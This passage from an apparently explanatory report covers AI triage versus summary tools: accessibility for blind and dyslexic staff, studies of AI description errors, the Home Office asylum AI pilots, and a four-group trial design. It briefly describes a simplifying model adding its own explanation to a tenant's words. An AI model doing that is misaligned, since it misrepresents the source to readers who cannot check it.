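Once the tool is in use, the officer could spend three hours every two weeks reading about 60 letters with its output hidden. These should come from all the mail, because 60 letters from the unflagged pile would include a hazard only about once in four sessions. Even 60 letters of unsorted mail contain only one hazard on average, and about 30% of the time they contain none, so the office should mix in five or six old hazard letters and show her the answers at the end.

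Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flight practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience. This supports the idea that frequent practice protects skills better than a long career does. However, the finding is only a correlation, and pilots who are good at manual flying may choose to do more of it. For colonoscopy, Siddique suggests spending time practising with the software off, but cites no test of whether this works.

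Readers can practise on the old letters instead of live work. This has some support from medical education, where simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some skills.

Nobody knows how often such sessions should take place. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. These figures are regulators' judgements, and they measure practice rather than skill. The complaints office can start with a session every two weeks, then lengthen the interval if scores on the old letters stay steady and shorten it if they fall.

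The main threat to the scheme is the time it takes. In the three hours of a practice session, the officer could read 60 flagged letters and find nine or ten hazards, while the session turns up about one new hazard. A manager will find it hard to defend spending the time on practice, and harder as the tool improves. Gan and Gan illustrate the danger with a mathematical model of an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker in the model, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker it stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% with the weakest.

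Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions and weren't measured in any workplace, but the incentive is real enough to plan for. The landlord should put the practice hours in the staffing plan when it buys the tool, before it commits the saved time to other work.

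## Serving readers who cannot easily read the original

Practice sessions, random samples and hidden flags all depend on an officer who can read a letter once she opens it. Suppose one of her colleagues is blind, and the tenant's letter about the rent and the boiler arrived on paper and was scanned. The scan is a picture, so it contains no text for his screen reader to speak aloud or send to a braille display. A flag on page three directs him to a passage but doesn't help him read it.

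Other readers can access the text but struggle to read it. An officer with dyslexia may need ten minutes for a letter that takes her colleagues three. An officer who learned English as an adult may not know the word "flue". A tenant with an intellectual disability who sits on the landlord's complaints panel may not be able to follow three pages about rent and boilers.

Some of these readers, such as the blind officer or somebody who cannot read the letter's language, need every word of the letter in another form rather than a shorter text. Transcriptions and translations are substitute outputs, but unlike summaries, they are meant to leave nothing out. With a transcription, the blind officer can search and skim the letter much as his colleagues do. The objections to summaries apply much less to a complete replacement.

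### Four accessibility rules

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Each rule in version 2.2 has a level of A, AA or AAA, with A the most basic. Two of the rules below help people find the part they want, and two give them something to read instead of the original.

| Rule | Level | What it requires | In the complaints tool |
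|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.1 Bypass Blocks | A | A way to skip material that several pages repeat | A link that jumps past the menus to the letter |
| 2.4.6 Headings and Labels | AA | Headings and labels that describe their topic or purpose | "Boiler and daughter's health", where "Section 3" would fail |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | A | A text alternative for pictures and other non-text content | The words of a scanned letter |
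| 3.1.5 Reading Level | AAA | Extra help or a simpler version when a text is hard to read | A plain-language version of the letter |

The guidelines cover web content, so they do not apply to every letter a landlord receives, but they are still a useful specification for a tool that staff use in a browser.

Rule 1.1.1 requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose", according to W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*. The right text therefore depends on what the picture is for. A decorative border needs no description. People open a tenant's scanned letter to find out what he wrote, so its alternative has to contain that. "Letter about rent and a boiler" would be a poor alternative, though it would be a good preview. If he had enclosed a photograph of the boiler, "photo of a boiler" would fail too, because a sighted officer would use the photograph to check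 the colour of the flame.

The same rule applies to the tool's own marks. A screen reader cannot announce a red bar beside the boiler sentence unless the software also supplies words, such as "possible hazard".

DAISY's *Non-text content*, guidance for publishers of accessible books, asks for both a brief text and an extended description when an image is as complicated as a chart. The brief text lets readers triage, deciding whether to read the extended description, which serves as a full replacement for the image. Publishers were using this approach before language models could write the descriptions.

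Rule 3.1.5 applies when a text requires more than a lower secondary education to read. *Reading Level*, a guide to the rule from the publisher Pearson, lists several remedies, including a simpler summary, a simpler version of the whole text, explanatory pictures and an audio version. Audio keeps every word, a simpler version of the whole text should keep every fact, and a summary drops some of both. An office could therefore follow the rule with a summary that left out the daughter's headaches.

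The simpler version comes in addition to the original, which limits the damage. One aim of the rule, according to W3C's *Reading Level*, is to help people with reading disabilities while still letting authors publish difficult material. A reader who suspects the summary has missed something can therefore go back to the full text, or ask somebody else to.

### Finding the right part by ear

A sighted officer can glance down a page and notice the word "headaches", but someone using a screen reader hears one word after another. Gadde and Bolchini (2014), in *From Screen Reading to Aural Glancing*, treated this as a basic obstacle to using complex web pages and looked for ways to give listeners direct access to the main sections.

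Headings are the usual way round it. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports what 1,780 screen-reader users, most of them blind, told the accessibility organisation in July and August. Asked what they would do first to find something on a long page, they answered:

| First step | Share |
|---|---|
| Move through the headings | 67.8% |
| Use the search function | 12.5% |
| Read through the page | 9.7% |
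| Move through the links | 6.7% |
| Move through the landmarks | 3.4% |

Landmarks are labelled regions of a page, such as the menu or the main content. The respondents were volunteers, and 58% called themselves advanced users, who were more likely than beginners to go to the headings first (72.1% against 41.4%). A new officer who has recently lost her sight may need to learn to navigate by headings before a well-structured letter helps her.

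Skip links seem to matter less. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* (2024), respondents ranked missing skip links last among 12 common problems, perhaps because people who can jump between headings rarely need another way past the menu.

Software can add the headings that tenants leave out of their letters. With "March rent charge" above page one and "Boiler and daughter's health" above page three, the blind officer could reach the hazard in two keystrokes. These have to be coded as headings, because a screen reader cannot jump to a line that is only bold. They also have to be accurate. If the software labelled page three "Other matters", a sighted officer might still notice the mention of the yellow flame while skimming, but a listener who skipped the section would miss it.

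In *Accessible skimming*, Ahmed, Borodin and colleagues (2012) built software that shortened articles for listening. In their test, 23 blind screen-reader users got through articles and searched them faster, and understood and remembered most of what they had read. That may be good enough for the news, but an officer looking for hazards also needs to know the rest.

Judd (2020), in *Skimming for the Visually Impaired*, describes a related experiment by the same group. Sighted people cut each sentence to a third of its length or less, using only its own words in their original order. Twenty blind people then listened to articles in full and in three shortened forms. All of them could say what the article was about after hearing the full text or the best of the short versions, and 80% could after hearing only the nouns. Comprehension fell as the versions got sparser, and the listeners felt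 they were losing important information.

For example, keeping only the nouns reduces the tenant's sentence "the boiler flame has gone yellow and my daughter keeps getting headaches" to "boiler flame daughter headaches". This keeps the headaches but drops "yellow", because it is an adjective.

In another part of the experiment, people had to find the answer to a question. They could press a key to switch between the short version and the full text, and the screen reader kept their place by repeating the last word the two had in common. They reached the answer 1.9 times as fast as when they listened to the whole article. This is a good model for a complaints tool because the short version contains none of the software's own wording and going back to the source takes one keypress. It doesn't help someone who hears nothing in the short version that makes them want to switch to the full text.

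### When the reader cannot see the mistake

Headings and skimming help only when the source is text. A reader who cannot easily see a picture depends on a description of it, and people are not good at telling when a description is wrong.

MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, watched six blind Twitter users go through 14 tweets with automatic captions, four of them completely wrong. The researchers had warned participants that some captions would be wrong. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton urged people to prove that the country's best days were not behind it, with a picture of her walking onto a stage. The caption tentatively described the picture as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One woman reasoned that an older man on a skateboard would fit the message. She said she never shared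 a photo without having her daughter look at it, yet she would probably have shared this one.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording of captions on 100 people with visual impairments. Some captions gave the chance of being right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat") and others the chance of being wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong"). When captions fitted the tweet badly, people who got the second kind reported less trust (1.8 versus 2.0 on a three-point scale). When captions fitted well, the wording made no difference to trust.

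This effect is small and occurs only when something seems odd. A bad summary of a tenant's letter will usually seem natural. "A problem with his boiler" is what one expects in a letter to a landlord, so a warning would give the blind officer no reason to doubt it. The confidence figures were also unreliable; for example, the software was 98% sure that an alligator on a golf course was a horse.

Image description has improved a lot since then. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described their photos in one sentence each, and 91.8% of these descriptions contained no errors. It did much worse at answering questions about the photos. It gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 22.2% of the 549 questions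 that could be answered from the photo, and declined to answer another 10.8%. When people asked it to read text, 34.6% of its answers contained something false, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones read text far better, but two other findings will probably hold for longer. People still rated the answers as trustworthy, at 3.76 out of 5, and they tended to give low ratings only when they already knew the right answer, discovered the mistake by acting on it, or had a sighted person nearby. For example, the app told one man that his cheese had no blue mould on it, but a friend could see the mould. An office that asks blind staff whether they are happy with its transcriptions will likewise hear only about the mistakes they discovered.

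The app was also inconsistent about private material. It read one person a letter about his salary in full but refused to read names and addresses to others. Complaints consist largely of names, addresses and personal problems, so a landlord should make sure its tool will read all of this before a blind officer has to rely on it.

### How blind people check an answer

Blind people have worked out many ways to check software's output. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes one person who scans the barcode on a can of beans, then checks whether the AI identifies it the same way. People also photograph things from several angles and compare the answers. When the AI behaves strangely with money or documents, one person hangs up and calls a human volunteer.

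All of this takes effort and may still fail. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) points out that each way of checking a spoken answer involves another person, device or trip, and that a second app does not always resolve the doubt. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind people trying out software that recognised groceries caught only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts.

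*The Perceptual Gap* (2026) distinguishes parts of a description that people can verify by touch, hearing or smell from parts, such as colour, that they often cannot. The one fact that makes the tenant's letter urgent is a colour in somebody else's home. *More Than Just Access* (2026) points out more generally that AI is least trustworthy where people have no other way to check it, and that this lack of alternatives is often why they turned to it.

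Software can do some of the work of comparing image descriptions. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) had three models describe each of nine pictures three times. Fifteen blind people then looked for unreliable claims in a single description, in a list of all nine descriptions of the same picture, or in a summary that grouped the points on which the models agreed and disagreed.

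| | Single description | List of nine | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims questioned per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Factual errors correctly spotted, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Sound claims wrongly questioned, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

The gain is large, but nine descriptions contain more errors to find than one does, so people did not become nine times better at spotting any given mistake. Chen and colleagues also chose pictures that were blurred, ambiguous or hard for models to interpret. The models would disagree less about clear typed letters, so the digest would be less useful for them.

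This method also can't reveal anything except disagreement. When people had several descriptions, they gave inconsistency as their reason for at least 94% of the claims they questioned. If all the models read "yellow" as "mellow", or all leave out the headaches, the digest will show agreement. In an experiment described earlier, the models that reviewed cancer papers did tend to omit the same things.

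A different approach is to let people examine the source themselves. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, which lets people explore a picture by touchscreen, layer by layer. This made blind people more sceptical of the AI's errors than a written caption did. The paper also warns that what people are given to check the AI's output is often inaccessible too. For example, a blind reader could not use a highlighted picture of page three to check the complaints tool's transcription.

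### Plain-language and easy-read versions

Plain language uses common words and short sentences. Easy-read versions, produced mainly for people with intellectual disabilities, go further and usually pair each short statement with a picture. To simplify a text, W3C advises keeping each paragraph to one topic. In *A.26 WCAG 2.2 Success Criterion 3.1.5 − Reading Level*, the Hong Kong government's Digital Policy Office also suggests a summary for readers with difficulties such as dyslexia.

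A language model can produce any of these in seconds, but there is much less evidence on whether they work for the people who need them than on image descriptions. Researchers often score simplified text with readability formulas, or ask people who read well to judge it. These formulas count features such as syllables and words per sentence, so they give "The flame is yellow" and "The flame is mellow" the same score, even though the sentences mean different things.

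A writer who simplifies a text may also be tempted to add to it. A model might turn the tenant's sentence into "The boiler flame is yellow. It should be blue." The second sentence is helpful and true of most gas boilers, but the tenant didn't write it. If he later disputes what he reported, or the explanation is wrong for his type of boiler, nobody will be able to tell his words from the model's. The office can put explanations in a separate note under its own name.

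The landlord should therefore test simplified letters with their intended readers. It could take 20 old letters, ask members of the complaints panel what is wrong, who is affected and what has to happen today, and compare their answers for the original and simplified versions. Each person should see only one version of any letter, so that they can't carry answers over from the other. The landlord should separate the results for readers with dyslexia, readers with intellectual disabilities and people reading in a second language. Someone fluent in Polish may do better with a full translation than with simpler English.

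### Whether to withhold summaries

The case for caution about summaries seems even stronger for readers who cannot check them. A sighted officer who distrusts "a problem with his boiler" can turn to page three. Her blind colleague may have only the summary, so an error in it can do more harm when he relies on it. On this view, the office should give him the same ranking and preview as everyone else and keep summaries out of the tool.

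The opposing argument is that designing for triage protects a kind of reading some people can't do. If an employee relies on a screen reader and a letter is a scan it can't read, a summary doesn't displace any careful reading. Without a replacement for the original, he has to ask a colleague to read him every letter or leave the job. Most screen-reader users have already chosen to use AI in this way. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% said they commonly used AI to describe images and 37.1% to summarise web pages or documents, and only 8.2% reported none of the listed uses.

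A complete transcription removes most of the conflict for a blind officer. It gives him the same letter his colleagues have, so he has the same reasons to be wary of summaries. If the office offers him only a summary, he gets less than they do, however good the summary is.

The conflict is harder to resolve for the officer with dyslexia, who can read the letter, but slowly. At ten minutes each, she would read 450 letters in 75 hours, while a colleague would read 1,500. A summary would let her keep up, but she would lose the checking and practice that her colleagues get from reading. Having the letter read aloud may recover much of the time and keeps all of the content, so the office should try that first. If she still needs a simplified version, she should have it.

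An officer with a reading difficulty shouldn't have to disclose a disability to get the simplified version, so it has to be available to everyone. Some hurried officers who read without difficulty will then use it as a shortcut. The office can reduce this by placing the simplified version one step beyond the full text and recording how often staff close a complaint without opening the letter in any complete form. This won't prevent every shortcut, but a few more shortcuts are better than shutting a capable officer out of the work.

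### The hazard letter in layers

For the tenant's letter, the tool could offer five layers, each of them available by keyboard and screen reader:

1. Navigation: the letter's place in the queue, the words "possible hazard, page 3" in place of a red mark, and headings for the rent and for the boiler and the daughter's health.
2. A preview in the tenant's own words: "'The boiler flame has gone yellow and my daughter keeps getting headaches', page 3. Also: rent charge."
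3. The full text of all three pages in the original order, with a description of anything enclosed. The software marks words it could not read as "unclear" and does not guess. Staff can listen to this text, enlarge it or have it translated.
4. An optional simplified version: "The boiler flame is yellow. The tenant's daughter keeps getting headaches. He paid his March rent twice. He wants one payment back by the end of the month." Each sentence links to the passage it came from.
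5. A named colleague who will read the scan aloud or explain the letter on request.

The blind officer would hear the preview, jump to the boiler heading, listen to all of page three and phone the tenant. He would use the full text as his colleagues use the paper. The panel member with an intellectual disability might begin with the simplified version and ask the named colleague about anything that puzzled her.

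The third layer carries most of the risk, because the other written layers draw on it. If the transcription loses the yellow flame, the preview and the simplified version lose it too, and the links between them will only confirm the mistake. Someone who cannot compare the transcription with the scan needs other protection:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second transcription by a different supplier's model, with disagreements read out | Misread words and numbers | Mistakes both models make |
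| The landlord's own records, such as the rent account and the boiler's service history | Wrong amounts, dates and addresses | Anything the records don't cover |
| A call to the tenant | Almost anything he remembers writing | Hazards nobody thinks to ask about |
| A sighted colleague who compares random transcriptions with their scans | Mistakes the software makes regularly | Most one-off mistakes |

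The officer can check the software's reading of the letter against the records. If the letter appears to say that the tenant paid £60 twice, but the account shows two payments of £600, the officer knows that the software has dropped a digit.

The second transcription is easy to produce, but its value depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first garbles the hazard in eight of the 200 hazard letters and the second repeats four of those errors. Comparing the transcriptions would expose the other four, but only someone who can see the scans could find the shared errors. A colleague who checked 100 of the letters at random, which would take five hours, would find about two of these, enough to show that there was a problem.

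Calling the tenant is the best safeguard when a letter might be urgent. He knows what colour the flame is, and his answer doesn't depend on any software. The officer should ask an open question, such as "What have you noticed about the boiler?", because a tenant who hears "Is the boiler faulty?" may just say yes.

Human help works only if it's quick and nobody has to justify asking for it. If the blind officer wants colleagues to check 50 of the 1,000 flagged letters, at three minutes each, the work will take them two and a half hours. The landlord should put that time in somebody's schedule. The landlord should also keep the work inside the office, because a volunteer on a public app shouldn't read about a tenant's rent or his daughter's health.

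## Testing a triage tool against a summary tool

An office choosing between previews and summaries would benefit most from a trial in which staff handled the same cases with each, but no published trial seems to have done this for a whole job. The closest is a 2024 test by the UK Home Office, the interior ministry, of two AI tools with staff who decide asylum claims.

### The Home Office pilots

These staff have to weigh the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, against the Home Office's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. One tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, wrote a short summary of the transcript. The designers left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple. The other, Asylum Policy Search, answered typed questions by finding and summarising the relevant country notes, and staff still had to open the full note. The summaries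 are substitute outputs. The search tool combines triage and substitution, since it leads staff to a note but also gives them an answer they could use in its place.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports these results:

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
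| Staff without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using the tool | 65% | 54% |
| Confidence in its output | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident, 5% not confident |

Technical specialists read all the summaries before anyone used them and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled those cases in the usual way. The confidence figures come from very few people. The 23% appears to come from the survey, in which case it represents six of the 26 people who replied.

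Reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's quality assurance system, to assess a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both groups and attributed none of the faults to the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect quality, but it did not publish the number of decisions checked. Even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot and found about half of them satisfactory in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 11 percentage points either way, so a substantial fall in quality could have gone unnoticed.

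The measure of decision quality was also unreliable. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the chief inspector's report on these decisions, Tuckett (2026) calculates that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers reviewed quality specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory. Random scoring errors tend to make two groups look more alike than they are.

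### What the pilots left open

The search tool saved 37 minutes and the summaries saved 23, but the search tool didn't necessarily work better. The tools did different jobs in different offices, and each had its own comparison group. The difference may only mean that searching country notes wastes more time than reviewing a transcript.

Staff also logged their own cases and knew whether they had the tool. Someone who hoped to keep it might have unintentionally recorded times that made it look good. The Home Office acknowledges that self-reporting has weaknesses and that it chose offices because they were available rather than typical.

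Removing the faulty summaries protected applicants, but it meant the pilot never showed what staff do with a bad summary. In effect, the Home Office tested the tool together with a specialist who checked all its work. If that specialist spent half an hour comparing each summary with its transcript, the check took longer than the 23 minutes it helped to save.

The Home Office looked into over-reliance by interviewing 11 users of the summary tool and 10 users of the search tool. None of the summary tool's users thought the summaries had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence, because shoppers in the product-review experiment seemed to underestimate how much a summary had influenced them. The evaluation gives no figures for how much of the transcripts or country notes staff opened.

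Even the 23-minute saving is ambiguous. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that this is time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves it only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That is mostly right, but there is a more charitable explanation. In Tuckett's staff survey, 73% said that in their unit the person who conducts the interview always or often decides the claim too. Users described the summary as a refresher, and it may have replaced only a second reading for those who had heard the testimony, but the first reading for those who took over a colleague's case. The evaluation does not separate these two groups.

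### The 2026 rollout and the legal dispute

The search tool reached all asylum decision-makers in July 2025. The summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026). By the end of July, Home Office specialists had checked 203 of its summaries. Of these, 22% failed, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law news service EIN. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed again.

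If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true failure rate at the first check was probably between 17% and 28%. Counting only the 30 that failed the second review gives 15%. Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the tool may not have got worse, because the marking seems to have changed. The Home Office, quoted by Illingworth, says a summary now fails if it is no use for getting to know the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a bad score for that cannot make it fail, so "a problem with his boiler" could pass.

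Open Rights Group objects in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries. That percentage relies on an estimate of the caseload, and it matters less than it seems to, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size. Two hundred summaries are enough to reveal a common fault. It is more worrying that the Home Office has stopped testing the search tool, as EIN reports, and that staff sent only seven reports of bad summaries to the feedback inbox in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, fewer than 50 summaries would produce seven bad ones, and the specialists alone checked 203.

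The group also found that monthly asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% from the same period a year earlier. Staffing and priorities could explain the drop, so it does not show that the tools slowed anyone down. But the time saved in the pilots has not visibly increased the number of decisions.

Three barristers set out the legal objections in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026). The law requires decision-makers to consider every material fact, and both tools write new text that may omit some. Without references, staff cannot easily check a summary. Applicants could spot mistakes, but the Home Office neither tells them about the tools nor shows them the output, which the barristers consider likely to be unlawful. The barristers also doubt that staff who still read everything can save much time, so they suspect that staff rely on the summaries.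 They want software that makes staff view the source and records that they did. A campaigning organisation commissioned this advice, and a court might disagree with it.

The government replies that its staff, not the software, decide claims. Norris told Parliament that decision-makers must read all the evidence, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document. In another answer, he said that the Home Office logs every question staff ask and can audit the logs. He added that the department has never given applicants details of its internal processes, and that AI has not changed this. In an earlier answer, he defended the pilots' methods, which the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed.

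In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that staff do not have to check the tools' output against the original. This is compatible with Norris's answer, because staff can read a summary and a transcript without comparing them. They also argue that a human signature does little good when AI has written what the person reads before signing. The Home Office could answer much of this by publishing how often staff open the transcript and how long they spend in it. Outsiders may struggle to find this out for themselves. In June 2026 the information regulator ruled that the department could withhold information requested about the pilots' evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

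### A trial with four groups

The complaints office can illustrate a better test. The trial would randomly assign readers to four groups, all of whom could open any letter:

- The **no-tool** group sees the letters in order of arrival.
- The **triage** group sees a rank, a flag and a preview that quotes the letter.
- The **summary** group sees 100 words on each letter.
- The **linked summary** group sees the same 100 words, with a link from each sentence to the passage it came from.

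The same model should produce all the output. Otherwise the triage tool might do better only because it used a better model. Both summary groups should get identical summaries, so that the links are the only difference between the groups.

The trial should use old letters, because the landlord has already dealt with the hazards in them. Testers can then leave faulty summaries and missing flags uncorrected without endangering tenants, and see what readers do about them.

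Each reader would get 500 letters, ten of which report a hazard, and work through them over ten weeks. Reading every letter would take 25 hours. If the real office has time to read only some of its mail, the trial should impose a similar limit on all four groups.

The organisers should also block other AI tools. In Tuckett's survey, 15% of decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones, and inspectors found that staff had misused Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. Without a block, some of the no-tool group might make their own AI summaries.

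The trial needs five measures:

| Measure | How to record it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source opened | Software logs each letter and page that a reader displays | A page can be on the screen without anyone reading it |
| Seeded facts caught | The reader names the hazard and says how urgent it is | "Boiler repair" would look like a catch |
| Time | Software logs active time | Breaks with a letter left open |
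| Decision quality | Two assessors who have read the whole letter, and don't know the reader's group, score the decision | Assessors with different standards |
| Later unassisted performance | Everyone reads a new set of letters without a tool, before the trial and after it | Differences that existed at the start |

The first two measures are most useful together. A reader who never displays page three of the tenant's letter has let the tool replace reading it. A reader who displays the page for a minute and still records "boiler repair" has a different problem, and adding more links won't solve it.

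Testing each of the four arrangements on a separate group of readers is worth the extra recruiting. Having each reader try all four in turn would take fewer people, because it would compare readers with themselves, but habits from one tool could carry over to the next, and nobody could tell which tool had caused a later loss of skill.

### How many readers it needs

The organisers should name one main comparison in advance, such as triage against summaries. Suppose readers catch 80% of the seeded hazards with one tool and 70% with the other. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (its power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of seeded items each group needs is

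*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)²,

or about 290. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

This formula assumes that items are independent, but ten letters read by one person provide less information than ten letters read by ten people, one each. If each person reads *m* seeded items, and results from the same reader have a correlation of *r*, the organisers must multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. With ten items per reader and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs about 550 items and 56 readers.

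Giving each person more seeded items reduces the number of readers, but with diminishing returns:

| Seeded items per reader | Items per group | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 410 | 82 |
| 10 | About 550 | 56 |
| 20 | About 840 | 43 |
| 40 | About 1,420 | 36 |

At this correlation, the test would need at least about 29 readers per group, however many items each reader had. The correlation is a guess that a small preliminary study should check. If it were 0.2, a test with ten items per reader would need 82 readers per group.

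With 56 readers per group, the organisers could prepare 56 piles of letters and give each pile to one reader from each of the four groups. The test would then compare all four tools on the same letters. If the organisers drew the seeded letters evenly from a stock of 80, each seeded letter would appear in seven piles, and no single odd letter could decide the result.

The whole trial would take 224 readers and up to 5,600 hours of reading. It would still leave some questions open:

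- If the triage and summary groups caught the same share of hazards, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. That would not prove the tools equally safe.
- Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take 208 readers per group.
- Testing all six pairs of groups, with a standard correction for making six comparisons, would take 86 readers per group.
- If the triage tool flags eight of every ten hazards, each group would have only about 112 readings of unflagged ones. The trial could then detect only a difference of nearly 20 points in how often readers catch those. Organisers who care most about such misses should seed more of them.

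One housing association could not find 224 readers, but several could run the trial together. The Home Office employs roughly 2,000 decision-makers, judging by Tuckett's figures on departures, so it could run its own version with old transcripts. Its triage group would see the full transcript with marks and topic headings instead of a summary. A small office could alternate the two displays weekly and count the seeded hazards staff catch, although it would need a long time to detect anything but a large difference.

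### Signs that a triage tool has become a substitute

Readers may behave differently once a trial ends, deadlines return and the tool becomes familiar. An office should therefore decide before launch what it will monitor, who will review the figures and how that person must respond to them.

| Sign | What may have happened | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Staff close complaints without opening the letter | The preview has replaced it | Reopen those complaints, and stop the software closing others of that type until somebody has opened the letter |
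| Staff view only the flagged passage, or leave the letter within seconds | The flag has replaced the rest of the letter | Open letters at page one, and have a colleague reread a sample |
| Case notes repeat the preview's wording | The preview has supplied the judgement | Have staff describe the problem in their own words with the preview hidden |
| Staff almost never add or remove a flag | They have stopped questioning the tool | Seed letters with wrong and missing flags |
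| Unflagged letters miss their deadline | "No flag" has come to mean "no hazard" | Assign hours to reading them, and sample the unread ones meanwhile |
| Staff catch fewer seeded hazards | They are less alert or less skilled | Hide flags until after the first reading, add unassisted practice, and withdraw the tool if the rate does not recover |
| Work stops when the tool fails | Staff no longer have a way to work without it | Rehearse a day without the tool, and restore staff if the backlog grows |

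The office can use the first few weeks to set a threshold for complaints closed without opening the letter, excluding decisions it allows staff to make from a preview. Suppose the officer closes 300 complaints a week and normally closes 3% of them, or nine, without opening the letter. Chance alone would push that number to 17 or more in only about one week in 100, so 17 is a reasonable point at which to look for a cause. If even one of the unopened letters reports a hazard, somebody should act the same day.

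Requiring staff to open the source is a weak safeguard by itself, because they can open a letter and close it without reading it. The rule that asylum staff must open the full country note has the same weakness. The Home Office's log of questions could help detect unread notes only if it also recorded which notes staff opened and for how long.

Managers can turn a triage tool into a substitute for reading without changing the software. Tuckett reports that the Home Office raised its productivity targets for asylum staff in July 2025, the month everyone got the search tool, though the report does not connect the two. In the same inspection, 84% of decision-makers surveyed said senior managers put quantity first. If a landlord raises an officer's daily target because previews are quick to read, she may have no time to open the letters. The landlord should then either lower the target or test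 the previews as it would test summaries, by measuring how many hazards staff catch from them alone.
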